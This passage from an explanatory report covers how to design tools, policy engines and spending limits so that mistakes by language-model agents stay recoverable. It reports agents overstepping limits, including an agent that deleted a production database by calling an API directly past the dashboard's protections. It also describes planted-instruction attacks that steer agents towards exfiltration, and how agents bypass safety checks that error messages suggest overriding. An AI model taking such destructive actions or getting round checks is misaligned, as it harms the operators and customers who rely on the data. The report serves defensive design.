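The method needs a good estimate of the value. With only one neural network making the estimate, the puck-pushing learner failed at the task and still needed many manual resets, so Eysenbach and colleagues normally used 20 networks. The learner can learn to avoid an unrecoverable state only after entering that state or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although a robot that breaks a wine glass has done more harm than one that pushes a block out of reach. Eysenbach and colleagues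 tested the method only in simulation.

### Learning from the order of events

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability of returning to the earlier state, over all ways of acting afterwards. Since this is hard to calculate, the researchers estimate it from the order of events. If records always show an egg whole first and broken later, the change probably goes only one way. They take two observations from the same run, shuffle them and train a neural network to predict which came first. When the network is nearly certain of the order, they treat the change as irreversible. They prove that their estimate of reversibility is at least half the probability that the agent will return if it keeps acting as it currently does, so an estimate near zero means that it almost never goes back.

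The estimate can serve as a penalty during training or as a filter that rejects an action and draws another. In a simulated garden where walking on grass ruins it, a learner with the filter reached its goal without ruining any grass. But that result doesn't count any grass ruined during the random-action runs that Grinsztajn and colleagues first used to train the estimator. In a pole-balancing task, random actions passed through the filter kept the pole up almost indefinitely, while the better of two standard learning methods managed at most 2,801 steps. That task suits the filter unusually well, since keeping a pole balanced largely means staying where recovery is possible. The penalty helped a learner solve all 1,000 levels of a set of Sokoban puzzles, in which a badly pushed box can make a level unsolvable.

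The sequence of events can also reflect habit. If an agent always looks up a customer's order before it opens the refund form, the records will make the change look irreversible when it isn't. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by assuming that the learner's behaviour keeps changing and stays partly random, but a shop would not want its agent to work that way. *Learning to Undo* (2025) also objects that looking only at events close together misses long routes back to an earlier state, and that one threshold fits badly when actions vary. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a similar classifier to check whether the learner's current state is irreversible, so that it can ask a person to intervene. The learner is already stuck by then, so this saves wasted time but doesn't prevent the mistake.

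### What carries over to language-model agents

The shop can make the comparison with inaction without a formula. Before the agent deletes an account, the shop can list what its staff could do for the customer if the agent did nothing, such as finding past orders or honouring store credit, and check which of these they could still do after the deletion. This comparison also avoids blaming the agent for changes that would have happened anyway.

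Calculating exact relative reachability is impractical for a system of realistic size because it compares all pairs of states. A shop with 1,000 accounts, each in one of three possible conditions, has 3^1000 states, a number with 478 digits. Planning programs can search for ways to reverse an action more efficiently if someone has written a complete formal model of the actions. In *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026), the search for a plan that might reverse an action took 46 milliseconds on average, and the search for one guaranteed to work took 4.2 seconds. Most outside services have no such model, so Kang and colleagues had a person write notes on how to reverse each tool's effects.

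The result also depends on what the description of a state includes. If it covers only the shop's own database, an email that leaks a customer's address counts as no change and incurs no penalty. Amodei and colleagues warned about this problem using the example of a spinning fan, which counts as constant or always changing depending on the description.

Choosing the size of the penalty is also difficult. Krakovna and colleagues set its weight, β, separately for each penalty and environment. They tried eight values and kept the one that scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the learner could not see. A real designer who could score those preferences would hardly need the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight, λ, and lowering it until the learner becomes useful. This is more practical but requires repeated training, and a business that rents a language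 model usually can't retrain it.

Recent work on language-model agents tends to leave the model unchanged and intervene in its choice of actions. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) returns a simulated environment to a checkpoint, tries each available action from there, and records successes, costs and critical errors. It uses the results to train a separate controller that chooses among the actions. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) lets the agent ask to return to a checkpoint. In one Sokoban puzzle, the agent undid six useless turns and kept the box it had already placed. Both methods need an environment that can return exactly to an earlier state, so they can't undo actions such as sending an email.

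The closest descendant of attainable utility preservation is the method of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. They replace the Q-values with scores from smaller language models and penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious baseline action, such as deferring to a person. The weight λ adjusts itself during use:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

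Here α is the rate of violations the operator will tolerate, and η sets the step size. With α at 10% and η at 0.1, a violation (a loss of 1) raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ stays level when one step in ten is a violation.

In a text-based adventure game, the unrestricted agent committed violations in 21.5% of steps. With a target of 15%, the rate fell to 12.7% and the score did not drop. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the score dropped by about a quarter. Violation rates also stayed close to their targets in a separate experiment on code changes. The game results are less impressive than they look, because the same model-based detector counted the violations and picked the baseline action.

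Overman and Bayati's scores cover things like harm and honesty, so the method no longer measures which options remain open. It also needs prompt feedback on whether each action caused harm, but a wrong refund may go unnoticed for weeks. Overman and Bayati say that a method for controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to rare catastrophes. A deletion like the one at PocketOS would count as a single violation in the average.

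## Designing tools so that mistakes stay recoverable

The shop rents its language model and can't retrain it, but it writes the agent's tools, so it can decide what happens when the agent calls one by mistake. In safety engineering, a forcing function is a design that blocks an unsafe step until some condition is met, so it works even on people who ignore warnings. For example, a microwave oven won't run with its door open.

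Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* (2024) describes a coding agent that made mistakes with relative file paths after it had moved to another folder, because these paths depend on the current folder. The mistakes stopped when the developers changed the tool to require full paths.

Most tools have no such protection against permanent loss. tianpan.co's *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* points out that developers list a tool for deleting customers alongside one for checking the weather, in the same format and neutral tone. Even a smarter model couldn't identify which calls it can undo, because that depends on the system that carries them out, and the shop can change that system.

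### Drafting before sending

If a shop's email tool takes an address and a text and sends the message immediately, one wrong argument can leak a customer's details. The shop can split it into two tools. `draft_email` takes an order ID and a text, fills in the address from the order, stores the message and returns a draft number. `send_draft` takes only that number. The agent can't change the text when sending, so the customer receives exactly the message that a person or an automatic check reviewed.

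Separating the draft tool from the send tool does little if the agent calls both in a row, because an agent that misunderstood the task when drafting will probably send the draft too. The main benefit is that the shop can add a check or a delay before sending and still let the agent draft freely.

Railway treats infrastructure changes in a similar way. It collects them in a draft that the user can review. De Arkland explains that agents connected to Railway's MCP server apply the changes with a separate tool marked as destructive, so the harness asks the user first. In May 2026 a customer, danniel-porto, reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that Railway's built-in agent had erased a database while investigating a crash. The support bot replied that the deletion was marked "Discarded" and had never taken effect. But by the customer's account, the agent had described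 the data as gone and suggested looking for a backup.

Abdelwahab says that the built-in agent stages all destructive operations for review, but that may not always have been true. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, another customer, johanstivenrengifo, describes the agent deleting a database along with the disk that held its data. The thread closed without a reply, so this could be a real exception or the same misunderstanding.

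### Deleting by marking

With soft deletion, the system marks a record as deleted, hides it, and erases it only after a retention window. When an agent's tool deletes a contact or document on etg24, a business data platform, the software adds a flag and a timestamp to the record, keeps its links to other records, and leaves it out of normal searches. If the agent deletes the wrong record through a valid call, the operator only has to clear the mark to recover it.

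Railway made this change to its API after the PocketOS deletion. Eleven days before that incident, on April 13, 2026, another customer had deleted the wrong volume and asked for the data back. A Railway employee replied in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* described it the same way. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), published on May 1, the same API request now starts a 48-hour window, as deletion in the dashboard already did. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delays deleting the backups too. Customers didn't have to change their scripts or their agents' instructions, since the request is the same.

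Forty-eight hours is short, because a volume deleted on Friday evening is gone by Sunday evening, before office staff return. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day window in which customers can restore deleted items through the same programming interface. By contrast, Akamai's *Delete a volume* describes a deletion that "cannot be undone".

The shop should base its recovery window on how long it takes someone to notice a wrong deletion. Even 30 days is too short for a customer who orders only at Christmas, but keeping deleted accounts for a year conflicts with customers' legal right in many countries to have their data erased. Staff therefore need a way to erase an account immediately, and the agent should not have access to it.

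Hidden data also takes up space. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer could not redeploy a service because the volume awaiting deletion still counted towards a resource limit, and asked for a way to force the deletion. Such requests pressure providers to add immediate deletion, which would make mistaken deletions permanent again if agents could use it.

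A retention window doesn't replace backups. It doesn't protect records that an agent overwrites instead of deleting. Even after the May change, Railway's backup guide warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. The guide recommends exporting the data separately for that case.

### Exact targets, expected state and batch ceilings

The request that deleted the PocketOS database identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits, which didn't show whether it belonged to staging or production. If every ID includes its environment, as in `live:4817`, a tool can refuse IDs from the wrong environment. The lookup tool should return IDs in this form so that the agent can copy them instead of constructing them.

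Sometimes the designer can remove the identifier. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a setting in older versions of Prisma, a database management tool for developers, that held the address of a scratch database. Prisma erased the database at that address without asking whenever it planned a change, and a developer who pasted in the wrong address would lose a real database. Version 8 plans changes without a scratch database, so the setting no longer exists.

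An exact ID can still point to a record that has changed since the agent read it. Suppose the agent looks up an account with no orders at 10:00, the customer places an order at 10:04, and the agent deletes the account at 10:05. A precondition check prevents this by making the call depend on the state that the agent saw:

1. The shop gives each account a version number that goes up with every change.
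2. The lookup returns the account with its version, say 6.
3. The agent includes 6 in its deletion call as the expected version.
4. The database compares the two numbers and deletes the account only if they match.
5. If the version is now 7, nothing changes, and the agent has to look up the account again.

The comparison and the deletion must form a single database operation, or an order could arrive between them. The error should also leave out the current version number, so that the agent cannot copy it into a second attempt without reading the account.

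Prisma 8 applies the same idea to a whole database. Each database records its version, and each planned change specifies the version it starts from and won't run on any other. Madden says this stops changes aimed at the wrong database, but it won't if staging and production are at the same version. The check can therefore supplement an identifier that includes the environment, but can't replace it.

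When a call affects several records, the agent can state how many it expects. If it expects two duplicates and its search for a common surname matches 212 accounts, the tool cancels the whole call. A fixed maximum, or batch ceiling, also stops an agent that wrongly concludes all 212 are duplicates. The shop can base the ceiling on normal work. Customers rarely have more than a few duplicate accounts, so a limit of three deletions per case would seldom block legitimate work. A limit per call would be weaker because the agent could make more calls.

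### Error messages and return values

Madden blames some of the damage on error messages. When older Prisma commands stopped before destroying data, the error named the option that would override the check, and an agent trying to finish its task could follow the suggestion. In one case he cites, a request about a single field ended with 87 tables deleted, because the project's settings pointed to the production database.

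Error messages in Prisma 8 end with steps that address the actual problem and are safe on any database. If a change made directly to a development database would destroy data, an unattended run stops and lists the destructive operations, and approval covers only those operations. With the older options, a user approved whatever the command turned out to destroy.

Success messages need the same care. In August 2026 a Railway customer, meirelon, reported in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the API kept confirming a deletion while the volume stayed in the list. The customer tried five times before the support bot explained the 48-hour retention window. The customer then suggested the message "queued for deletion — retained for 48h". An agent that saw the same contradiction might well conclude that the deletion had failed and look for a more drastic method.

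### The delete-account tool, before and after

The shop's original tool accepts anything that might identify a customer and deletes whatever matches. The new version combines most of these techniques.

| | Before: `delete_account` | After: `close_account` |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | `customer`: a name, email address or account number | `account_id`: the full ID with its environment; `expected_version`: the version from the last lookup |
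| Effect | Permanently deletes every match | Hides one account for 30 days, after which a separate program erases it |
| Ceiling | None | One account per call, three per case |
| Return value on success | "OK" | "Closed live:4817. Nothing erased yet. Use restore_account within 30 days to undo." |
| Return value on failure | "Error" | The check that failed, confirmation that nothing changed, and a safe next step |

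Here is how the two versions handle three mistaken calls.

| Mistake | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|
| During a trial on a copy of the shop's data, the agent calls the live tool with a test account's ID | The number 4817 also exists in the live system, so a real customer's account is gone | "test:4817 is not a live account. Nothing changed. Use the test tool for test accounts." |
| The customer places an order after the agent has looked up her account | The account is gone, along with the new order | "The account has changed since your lookup. Nothing changed. Look it up again." |
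| The agent takes a father and son for one customer and deletes the son's account | The son's account is gone | The account closes, and the agent or staff can restore it for 30 days |

The new tool does not prevent the third mistake, because the ID is exact, the version is current and the agent is under its ceiling. Only the retention window helps, by keeping the closed account hidden but restorable. If the agent closes 20 accounts a day and gets 1% of them wrong, about six of the 600 accounts hidden at any time will be mistakes. In the scheme by Waghmare and Sufi, the deletion moves from R4 to R1 as long as nobody outside has noticed it. But if the son tries to log in and can't, restoring his account won't bring back the order he gave up on.

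### What other providers do for agents by default

Some providers leave out the most dangerous tools. The MCP server of Render, a cloud host, can't delete services or databases, although it can change a service's configuration. When Railway designed its first MCP server, it argued that an agent without delete tools is much less likely to do something destructive. Railway's documentation now lists a tool that deletes feature flags, the switches that turn parts of a program on or off, and marks it as destructive.

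PlanetScale, a database host, lets agents with write access change data but blocks any update or deletion without a condition limiting which rows it affects. It also blocks the command that empties a whole table. These rules catch a forgotten condition, but a badly chosen one can still match every row. Checking the number of affected rows against an expected count would catch that mistake. Before a change to the database's structure, PlanetScale's server prompts the model to ask for human confirmation, so this safeguard works only if the model follows the instruction.

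Prisma has gone further in stages, starting with version 6.15, which recognises common coding agents and asks for explicit confirmation before they force a database reset (Prisma, 2025). In version 7, according to Prisma's documentation, the agent currently explains the risk, asks the user and records the consent itself. The check therefore also depends on the agent reporting the answer truthfully. Madden considers such checks insufficient, and Prisma 8 has no reset command.

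Larger cloud companies mostly supply controls that customers have to set up. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, labels calls that come through the MCP servers it manages, and customers can write a rule that lets those calls read files but not delete them. Servers that customers run themselves don't add the label automatically. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* explains how to write similar rules. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* also includes a ready-made tool for deleting resources from a cluster of servers. Supabase, another database host, recommends a read-only mode, but customers have to turn it on.

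These are vendors' accounts of their own products, and they include no figures on how many mistakes the defaults have prevented. An operator can't assume a provider's agent tools are safe by default, even when the provider offers all the necessary controls.

### When the agent does not use the safe tool

An agent with a general shell or a broad token can bypass even a well-designed safe tool. In the PocketOS case, the agent got around the dashboard's protections by calling the API directly. Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that holds a database's credentials.

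Retention and version checks should be built into the database, storage service or API that every request must pass through. Railway's May change does this for retention, since the delay applies whichever program sends the request. In the shop's case, the database should hold the closed accounts and compare the version numbers. The agent's database login should let it mark an account as closed but not erase it, and only the separate program that erases old accounts should have a login that can. The same limits would then apply to a faulty tool, a badly written script and an agent working from a shell.

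The safe tool is still useful because the database has no information about the agent's task. The database can reject an outdated version, but only a tool tied to the task can detect that a valid live ID is the wrong one to use during a trial.

Protection built into a resource also fails if the agent can access a credential that can remove that protection. Railway's *Public API* describes an account token that can do anything its owner can do. *Changelog #0315* (November 2026) describes an update that lets administrators see and revoke every token in a shared workspace. Previously, only a token's creator could do so. The update makes forgotten tokens easier to find but doesn't reduce what each one can do.

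For email, the nearest equivalent is the shop's outgoing mail server, which can hold every message for a few minutes no matter which program wrote it. Once a message leaves that server, the shop no longer controls every copy.

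## Rules, allowlists and spending limits enforced outside the model

Some of the shop's rules concern its business more than any one tool. For example, it might refuse refunds on orders more than 90 days old or want staff to approve large refunds. The quickest way to give the agent such a rule is to write it into the prompt. But the model reads the prompt as text, along with the customer's messages and the results of earlier calls, and then generates its next call without anything checking that call against the rule.

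Agents do break rules of this kind. Zhong and colleagues collected 38 reports in which an agent ignored an instruction it still had, and 28 in which the harness had dropped the instruction while condensing a long session. A better model might fix the first problem, but no model can follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* therefore recommends treating the model as untrusted and checking its calls when the harness runs them. Instructions in the prompt remain useful, because an agent that can see the refund rules will propose fewer calls that the harness must block.

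### How a policy engine decides

A policy engine is a program that checks each proposed tool call against written rules before the harness runs it:

1. The harness passes the engine the tool's name, the arguments and any relevant facts from elsewhere, such as which customer is logged in.
2. The engine finds the rules for that tool and tests their conditions.
3. It returns allow, ask or deny. "Ask" sends the call to a person as an approval prompt.
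4. If several rules match, deny beats ask, and ask beats allow.
5. If no rule matches, the engine denies the call.
6. It logs the call, the rules that matched and the decision.

When deny rules override allow rules, adding a permission can't accidentally cancel a prohibition. Denying by default makes the policy an allowlist, which lists what may run, rather than a denylist, which lists what may not. If the shop adds a tool for issuing store credit and forgets to write a rule for it, an allowlist blocks the tool and someone soon notices, while a denylist lets the agent use it without limit.

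A short policy for the shop agent could look like this.

| Rule | Tool | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `refund_charge` | The order is more than 90 days old | Deny |
| 2 | `refund_charge` | The amount is over $100 | Ask |
| 3 | `refund_charge` | The amount is $100 or less | Allow |
| 4 | `look_up_order` | The order belongs to the customer who opened the case | Allow |
| 5 | `draft_email`, `send_draft`, `close_account`, `restore_account` | None | Allow |

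Rule 5 has no conditions because these tools already have their own protections. Four calls show how the rules combine.

| Proposed call | Matching rules | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $50 on an order from 12 days ago | 3 | Allow |
| Refund $180 on the same order | 2 | Ask |
| Refund $40 on an order from 120 days ago | 1 and 3 | Deny, because deny wins |
| Look up another customer's order, as a planted instruction demands | None | Deny by default |

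The first call's amount and date are within the rules, but it could still be a mistake, since the customer may really have placed two orders. A policy engine limits how large and unusual a mistake can be, but it lets ordinary-looking mistakes through.

The decision also depends on where the engine gets its facts. In a similar 90-day rule in AWS's post, the model fills in the order date as one of the call's arguments, so an agent that gets the date wrong could get past the rule. The shop's engine should instead read the date from the order system and the customer's identity from her login. Another AWS example takes the customer's tier from the login token because the model cannot alter it.

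### Rules written in advance

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules that a harness can enforce. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a money transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is asking the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a different action or make the model reconsider. When no rule applies, the action goes ahead, so AgentSpec protects only against dangers that someone has foreseen.

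Wang and colleagues wrote rules from descriptions of 25 kinds of risk, then gave a coding agent 30 risky instructions for each kind, 750 in total. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. In two of the categories, the agent's code did not contain the flaw the instructions asked for. Without these categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's claim of "over 90%". The researchers inspected the flagged programs, judged 58 of them harmless and let them run.

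The experiment provides little evidence about deletion, because the agent refused all 30 instructions to delete sensitive files and the rule against doing so was never tested. Many of the other categories concern ordinary programming flaws, such as a badly chosen random seed, which a developer can fix later.

In tests with a robot agent on household tasks, the rules stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks the agent completed fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. Checking the rules' conditions took about 3 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds.

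Writing rules by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write them from a tenth of the cases. On the remaining cases, its rules caught 87.26% of the risky code. Some of the misses came from rules that were too literal. For example, a rule against deleting critical configuration files might list only the files in o1's examples and miss similar ones. For the robot, o1 turned a vague requirement about pouring liquids safely into a rule that was too broad, banning all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

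### Command text and effects

Filters on shell commands fail in much the same way as that list of files. Most coding harnesses compare the text of a command with a set of patterns before running it. Zhong and colleagues counted 120 default rules in Codex (4,700 lines of code) and 122 in VS Code Copilot (5,600 lines). Adding more patterns helps only a little, because the text of a command does not determine its effect.

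To block deletion, a filter must recognise `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and any script that does the same thing. A harmless-looking command can also do almost anything. `cargo build` compiles a program written in Rust, but it also runs scripts supplied by the packages the program uses. If one of those packages is malicious, the build can read the user's login keys, and neither a filter nor a person approving the command can detect this from the text `cargo build`.

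A rule on effects applies where the change takes place. If the operating system refuses writes outside the project folder, it blocks them whether they come from `rm`, a Python script or a build tool. Codex combines this kind of sandbox with a separate policy on when to ask the user. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its default local sandbox turns off network access and allows writes only in the workspace. Within the workspace, it keeps two folders read-only: `.git`, which holds the project's version history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's own settings. If the agent could edit those settings, it could loosen its own restrictions.

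AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* describes the same idea for scripts on production servers. A script can access the system only through a fixed set of operations, and the program running it checks each operation against a policy. A script meant to read a log file can then do only that, even if its code includes a command to delete something.

Rules on effects have problems too. A sandbox that allows writing in the project folder lets an agent delete a week's work there as easily as a temporary file. It can also block legitimate tasks, such as running tests that need files elsewhere. Harnesses then offer to rerun the command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to switch the sandbox off.

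A local sandbox also can't interpret requests to outside services, such as the request that deleted the PocketOS database. A network rule could have blocked all requests to Railway, but only Railway could have refused the deletion while allowing changes to web domains.

The shop agent is easier to restrict because it has no shell. `refund_charge` does only one thing, so a rule about the tool and its amount is effectively a rule about refunds. This holds as long as the agent has no other route to the payment account, such as a token left in a file.

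### Rules written for one task

A fixed policy must permit every action the agent might need across all its cases. The shop's rule 5 lets the agent close an account even when a customer has asked only about a delivery date. A policy written for the individual case could leave out the tool for closing accounts. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write such a policy from the user's request and revise it as the agent works. Rules allow or forbid calls based on the tool and its arguments. Progent checks the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule covers.

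In their example, a user asks the agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The policy changes as follows:

1. At first it allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes adding the tools for this.
3. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting Slack messages to that recipient.
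4. One of the messages contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A model that falls for it would propose adding the email tool.

Progent applies step 3 automatically because it only removes permissions. The proposals in steps 2 and 4 add permissions, so they need approval. To distinguish the two, let A(P) be the set of all calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

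A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that P′ would allow and P would not. If it finds one, the change is an expansion. The model can therefore be wrong or deceived, and the agent still can't gain a permission without approval.

Shi and colleagues tested this mainly with GPT-4o, an older model, on two benchmarks that test agents against planted instructions. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, Progent cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Only 6% of policy changes on AgentDojo expanded the agent's permissions, so a person would have had few expansions to review.

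However, the researchers approved every expansion automatically in these runs, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee against new permissions did not apply, so the main results measure how well GPT-4o wrote and revised the rules. The first policy, written from the request alone and never changed, reduced successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the policies, the figure was 0%, but the experiment assumed a reviewer who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients.

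*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, a 2026 assessment of several such defences, points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete hand-written rules, which people often get wrong, and that planted text could lead the update step to loosen the policy. The solver prevents this loosening only if someone refuses the bad expansions.

A more serious problem for the shop is that Progent assumes that the user is honest and that attacks arrive through the material the agent reads. The shop agent's users are its customers, and some of them lie. If a customer asks for refunds on her last three orders, a model writing the policy from her request would allow all three. The shop's own rules must therefore take priority over that policy. Progent supports this with fixed policies ranked by priority, so an organisation's prohibition overrides anything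 written for the task.

The experiments did not cover overreach or honest mistakes. A policy written for a single case should help with overreach, since an agent asked to issue a refund would have no permission to close an account. It would do little to prevent a refund to the wrong person, which uses the same permissions that the task requires.

The reply to a denied call also needs careful wording. Progent's default reply includes the reason for the denial and an instruction to "try other tools or arguments" to finish the task. That is reasonable if the policy covers every tool. If the agent also has an unrestricted shell, the instruction encourages it to look for a way around the rule, as the error messages in older Prisma commands did.

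### Who maintains the rules

AWS has sold a policy engine for agents as part of its Bedrock AgentCore service since March 3, 2026. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), security, compliance and operations teams can write the rules without changing the agent's code. Tool calls pass through a gateway, which checks them against policies in Cedar, an open-source rule language. Cedar denies by default, and "forbid" overrides "permit" regardless of the order of the rules. Its basic answer is allow or deny, so a rule like the shop's rule 2 needs an additional approval step. The gateway also omits tools that the policy would always deny from the list it gives the agent, so the model doesn't try to call them.

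AWS offers a sample rule that lets one named agent account make refunds under $500. A shop might copy the rule and never revisit the limit, even if its average refund is $50. Over-broad rules also accumulate because people notice a rule that is too strict sooner than one that is too loose. Someone complains when a strict rule stops a case, but a loose rule causes no trouble until the agent makes a mistake that the rule should have stopped. Staff therefore have more reason to add exceptions than to remove them.

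Editing a rule can accidentally make it permit more. In one of AWS's examples, a policy allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. An editor then adds a condition that limits the exception to orders of more than 200 units. The longer rule looks stricter, but it allows the discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused.

Cedar comes with an analysis program that converts policies into mathematical formulas and would report this change as "more permissive". It can also detect rules that can never apply, such as one requiring a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, and allow rules that a deny rule always overrides. AWS uses the same analysis to correct policies that a language model has translated from plain English. The company says this significantly improves their accuracy but gives no figures.

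The analysis can show that a limit has changed, but not that the original $500 was too high. To judge that, the shop needs someone who owns the policy and reads its log. If there has been no refund over $80 in six months, the owner can lower the threshold in rule 3. Exceptions should have an expiry date, so that a permission for one clean-up ends with the clean-up. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes a log-only mode that records decisions without enforcing them, which the owner can use to see what a stricter rule would block.

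### Limits are rules with memory

All the rules so far check one call at a time. Rule 3 would allow the same $50 refund a thousand times in a row. To prevent this, the engine has to keep a record of what the agent has already done.

| Limit | What the engine remembers | Example for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Cap per action | Nothing | Staff must approve refunds over $100 |
| Rate limit | Recent calls | Two refunds a minute |
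| Daily total | The sum over the last 24 hours | $6,000 in refunds |
| Running cost | What the agent's model calls have cost so far | $2 per case |
| Breaker | Recent calls, and whether the breaker has tripped | Stop the agent if it requests an eleventh refund within ten minutes |

A rate limit refuses a call but lets the agent carry on and try again later. A circuit breaker stops the agent until a person restarts it, which is useful when the agent is stuck in a loop and would otherwise keep trying.

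Together, these limits put a bound on the damage:

loss ≤ the smaller of C and r × m × T

Here C is the cap on the total, r is the number of actions a minute, m is the largest amount per action, and T is the number of minutes until someone notices and stops the agent. Suppose the shop agent goes into a loop and makes 10 refunds a minute, averaging $50 each, and nobody notices for 30 minutes. Without a cap, the loss is 10 × $50 × 30 = $15,000. If every refund were at the $100 limit, it would be $30,000.

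To set a cap, the shop has to know its normal refund volume. Suppose it makes 100 refunds worth $5,000 on an ordinary day, and 180 worth $9,000 on a busy day after the holidays. The table is for a runaway loop that starts before the agent has made any other refunds and would make 10 a minute if nothing slowed it down.

| Limits in force | Loss in 30 minutes | Loss in 8 hours | Effect on a busy day |
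|---|---|---|---|
| None | $15,000 | $240,000 | None |
| $6,000 daily cap | $6,000 | $6,000 | 60 refunds have to wait |
| Two refunds a minute | $3,000 | $48,000 | Little, since refunds average one every few minutes |
| Both | $3,000 | $6,000 | 60 refunds have to wait |
| Breaker at the eleventh refund in ten minutes | $500 | $500 | None unless refunds bunch together |

The slower rate helps most when someone is watching, because it gives them time to react. The cap helps most overnight, when nobody is.

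The cap is also the only limit in the table that regularly creates extra work. On the busy day, it stops the agent after 120 refunds and leaves 60 for staff, which would take them five hours at five minutes each. Raising the cap to $9,000 would avoid this, but the shop could then lose $3,000 more in a runaway. A better choice is to have the engine switch from allow to ask once the total reaches $6,000. Customers would still get their refunds, and the first approval prompt would alert whoever receives it that something unusual is happening.

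The breaker looks best in the table because a busy day and a runaway loop differ much more in speed than in total. Even 180 refunds over eight hours average fewer than four every ten minutes. But the breaker misses slow errors. An agent that misreads a new returns policy and makes one wrong refund every five minutes would never trip it and would lose $4,800 in eight hours. The daily cap would barely limit this loss, so the shop still has to check a sample of refunds.

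If the daily cap resets at midnight, a loop that begins late in the evening can spend the full amount twice, once on each side of midnight. Applying the cap to total spending over the previous 24 hours prevents this.

### Counting correctly

In August 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to an agent's earlier calls. For example, a rule can allow a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned, which stops the agent from paying an account number it made up. The shop could likewise allow refunds only for charges that an earlier lookup returned.

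Limits on total spending are easy to get wrong. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes a $5,000 cap on transfers and an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is zero when each request arrives, so all three go through and the agent spends $6,000. Changing one word makes the rule add up requests instead, so the third request brings the total to $6,000 and the engine denies it.

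The same problem could affect a cool-down, a minimum wait between actions. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example rule that forbids a transfer within a minute of the last completed one. By the same reasoning, two simultaneous transfers would both pass, because neither has completed when the engine checks the other. The rule can't simply count requests instead, because each request would match itself and the engine would block every transfer.

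The largest gap for the shop is that Dogwood's totals in AgentCore cover only one session. AWS warns that the caller supplies the session's ID and can reset a count by starting a new session. This can happen unintentionally. If the shop opens a new session for each case, its $6,000 "daily" cap applies separately to each of the 400 cases, and the agent could refund $2.4 million without exceeding the cap. Adding or changing one of these rules also ends the current sessions, so adjusting a limit at noon resets the totals to zero.

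The shop should therefore keep the refund total in its own database or payment system, where all sessions share it. Before each refund, a single database operation checks the total against the cap and adds the new amount, so two simultaneous refunds can't both use the last $50. If the payment fails, another operation subtracts the amount.

Rules with memory are also harder to maintain. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis doesn't work on them, so nobody can check automatically whether an edit has loosened a limit. The engine must also store a reliable history of calls, which may contain customers' details. The shop can reduce both problems by using only a few such rules.

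### The cost of running the agent

An agent can also lose money just by running, because model providers charge for tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that retries a failing tool all night and uses up its token budget. AWS's gateway can limit each user's requests, tokens and connection time. All three limits are useful because a retry loop produces many requests, a long chain of reasoning uses many tokens, and a slow research task may hold a connection open while making few requests and using few tokens.

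These limits apply per second or per minute, so they cap the rate of spending but not the total. Suppose the limit is 200,000 tokens a minute and a million tokens cost $5. An agent that runs at the limit for ten hours overnight uses 120 million tokens, which cost $600. The second half of the bound, r × m × T, alone determines this total, with T equal to ten hours.

The harness can cap the total by adding up the cost of each model call and stopping at a set amount per case. With a limit of $2, the shop's 400 daily cases can't cost more than $800 in model calls, even if every case ends in a loop. When a case reaches the limit, the harness should hand it to staff with a list of the calls already made, because the agent may have stopped between refunding the charge and telling the customer.

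## Dry runs, previews and staging environments

A policy engine can allow a bulk deletion before anyone knows which records it would delete. A preview shows an action's effects in advance, and there are three ways to make one.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Dry run by the real system | Which live records or resources the action would change | Effects on other systems, and changes that happen after the dry run |
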